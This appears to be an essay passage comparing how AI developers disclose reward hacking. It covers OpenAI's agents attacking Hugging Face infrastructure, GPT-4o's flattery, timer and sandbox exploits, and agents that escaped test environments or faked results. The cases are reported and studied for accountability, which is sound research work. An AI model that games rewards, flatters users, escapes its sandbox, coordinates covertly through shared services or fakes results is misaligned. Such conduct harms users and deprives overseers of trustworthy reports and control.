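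Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can adapt, and OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had adapted them. Without the prompt, readers can't tell exactly which instructions the agents broke. The wording can matter, since OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its production system prompt and software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

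Outside investigators had no access to training. Wijk and colleagues list the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned remedies as outside their scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The claim that cheating grew during training therefore depends on OpenAI's own review. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

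### The accounts compared

The first four rows of the table below cover cases from closed developers. The row on the Hugging Face attack itself is based on the outside investigation, and the row above it is based on OpenAI's review of training.

| Case | Reward specified | Data available | Example outputs | Frequency | Training step of onset | Fix | Effect on other behaviour | Reproducible by outsiders |
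|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Purpose only | No | None | None | None | Update withdrawn | Standard tests looked good | No |
| Goblins | Purpose only | No | A few | Yes | By model release | Reward removed, data filtered | Yes, traced | No |
| Training before the Hugging Face attack | No | No | A few, described | Graphs | Graph of part of a run | Mostly plans | Yes | No |
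| The Hugging Face attack | Partly | No | Up to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning | Yes | Not a training run | Outside scope | Yes | No |
| R1 | Formulas, but not the reward model | A sample | None | None | One graph | Few steps with learned rewards | Programming score | Finished model only |
| Tülu 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None | Higher beta, choice of checkpoint | 12 tests | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | None | None | Not stated, but checkpoints are public | Mixed domains | Benchmark scores | Yes |
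| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Project's tests | No | Commands described | None | "Later stages" | Blocked commands | Steps per task | Finished model only |

People who favour open reports could argue as follows:

1. To check a claim of reward hacking, a reader needs to know how the reward worked, what the policy did to earn it, and what else changed as a result.
2. Open reports supply this information.
3. Closed accounts leave it out.
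4. Open reports therefore show what closed accounts omit.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much a thumbs-up counted toward the reward. With Tülu 3, a reader can recalculate the reward for any answer and see that the verifier checked whether the answer met the constraint, but not whether it followed the instruction.

Open reports also describe settings that failed. The Tülu 3 team published answers from a run with a beta that was too low, and Pyatkin and colleagues reported results with and without a reward model. The closed accounts describe what went wrong with a released or tested model, but not what happened under other rewards, so they help little in choosing between rewards.

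Outsiders can correct an open result. GitHub users, for example, found an exploit in CUDA-L1's kernels that the developers had missed, and the team later lowered the average speedup it claimed. To correct OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, outsiders needed an invitation to the company's offices.

The columns on examples and frequency are evidence against the second premise. Of the four open reports, only Tülu 3's includes over-optimised answers, and none gives the share of answers that exploited the reward. CUDA-L1, a rare exception, counts the kernels that exploited its timer. An outsider could work out a rate for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from the released material, but not for R1's helpfulness run.

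Closed developers have published more about models' wider behaviour, so the third premise fails there. Open reports typically give benchmark scores, which can show that a model got worse at programming but not that it started to deceive its graders. OpenAI cites several closed developers' documents in which frontier models, at checkpoints during training, reasoned about what their grader would reward without special prompting. Anyone could look for the same thing in the Olmo 3 checkpoints, but Ettinger and colleagues don't report having done so.

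Model size may explain part of the difference. Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters, and a model that can't find a flaw in its sandbox can't exploit one. Size can't explain the whole difference, because Qwen3-Coder-Next's agents also tried to get round the restrictions in their environment, and the replication on Olmo 3 found some misbehaviour on unrelated tests. Outside researchers ran those tests, using settings they had designed to encourage hacking.

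The conclusion therefore holds for how a reward worked and whether anyone can rerun it, but closed developers' accounts contain more evidence about how often models cheat and what else they then do. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence.

### R1's missing data

R1 is the weakest of the three main open cases because DeepSeek withheld its training data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher describes a commentary criticizing the *Nature* article for covering the data in a single sentence, which says, in effect, that it all came from the internet. The supplement gives the number of mathematics and programming questions but, according to the researcher, leaves out where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, and whether they contain bias or raise copyright problems.

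The criticism is slightly too broad, because DeepSeek names Codeforces and AtCoder as sources of programming problems, but it applies to most of the data. This limits what readers can conclude about rewards, since they would need the questions themselves to tell whether the reference answers were wrong, or whether the general requests alone could have lowered R1's programming score.

Stanford CRFM is a research centre that scores AI developers on what they disclose, and its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* supports the critic. Each indicator is worth one point or none. DeepSeek gets 5 of the 20 points for data. It gets zero on whether a named third party has access to the data and on whether the data is described well enough for others to replicate. It does get the points for listing the stages of training and explaining the objective of each.

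A developer can score zero on an item in this index despite publishing relevant information, and can earn a point without making its rewards checkable. DeepSeek gets no credit for disclosing the computation used in the final training run, although Stanford CRFM notes that readers can estimate it from the published processor-hours. DeepSeek did get credit for describing its training stages, but outsiders still can't score a reply with R1's helpfulness model.

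Other laboratories can partly make up for missing data by repeating a method. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI models' outputs. DeepSeek denied this to the referees of its *Nature* paper. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said in a *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe could work without such outputs. Replication is less useful for checking DeepSeek's account of reward hacking in R1, because it can't show what happened in DeepSeek's own run.

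### How much of the method a report must reveal

For many exploits, a description of the flaw is enough to help other developers. CUDA-L1's timer stopped before all the work had finished, and anyone with a similar timer can test it for the same flaw in an afternoon. Developers can also check whether a project's history contains solutions, or whether an agent can reach a hidden library, as OpenAI's did. A developer can publish this much without revealing its model's size, training data or algorithm. Other companies can also follow the goblin investigation by comparing the words in their own high- and low-scoring answers, without seeing OpenAI's reward.

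Over-optimisation requires more disclosure because there may be no single flaw behind it. To understand Tülu 3's empty paragraphs, a reader needs to know what the verifier checked, how large the reward was and how strongly the KL penalty constrained the policy. To explain GPT-4o's flattery in similar detail, OpenAI would have to publish what each reward measured and the rewards' relative weights before and after the update. Ideally, it would also publish the results of a run without user ratings. It could do this without releasing the ratings themselves, which come from users' private conversations.

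Some claims can't be checked without the whole environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, a large allowance for reasoning, a shared service they could turn into a message board, and a mistaken belief about the scorer. Removing any one of these might have changed the outcome. Claims that hacking causes wider misbehaviour have the same problem, because the result may depend on the prompts, the tests and everything else the model learned. In the Olmo 3 replication, researchers replaced Anthropic's private materials with their own, and most of the effect came from one of six tests. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's finding is fragile or the substitutes were too different from the originals.

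Closed developers' most important evidence concerns wider misbehaviour, and checking it requires more disclosure than checking their other evidence. A little more detail from them is therefore unlikely to settle the matter.

### Reasons for withholding

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for withholding material. Wijk and colleagues put more than 100 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 and had them paraphrase others. It also removed some figures, such as details of transcript length. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

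OpenAI's concern is understandable, though the investigators' report doesn't explain it. A competitor could train a model on raw reasoning, and the length of a transcript gives some idea of how much computation a model uses. Training environments are probably even more valuable, because a model learns to program from the same tasks on which it learns to cheat. The case for withholding the weight on a thumbs-up, or the number of data sets in the goblin audit, is much weaker, because it is hard to see what a rival could build with either.

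The open releases show that developers can publish far more than closed developers do. Ai2 released its data, verifiers and checkpoints, but it is a non-profit and has less to lose by publishing. DeepSeek is the better comparison because it is a company whose models compete with OpenAI's. It published its reward formulas, its judging prompt and R1's weights, which people had downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025. The downloads don't prove that publishing did DeepSeek no harm, and the company kept its data and reward models private. In the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, Tunstall warned that without a norm of sharing much of the process, it becomes very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks.

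Confidential access for outside investigators is a compromise. It has already produced a better explanation of one attack, but it also has drawbacks. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

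The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. For the worst of these, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. With that access, they could retrain a model without a suspect reward and see whether the behaviour disappeared. The public would still have to trust the investigators, whereas anyone who doubts a claim about Tülu 3 can download its verifier.
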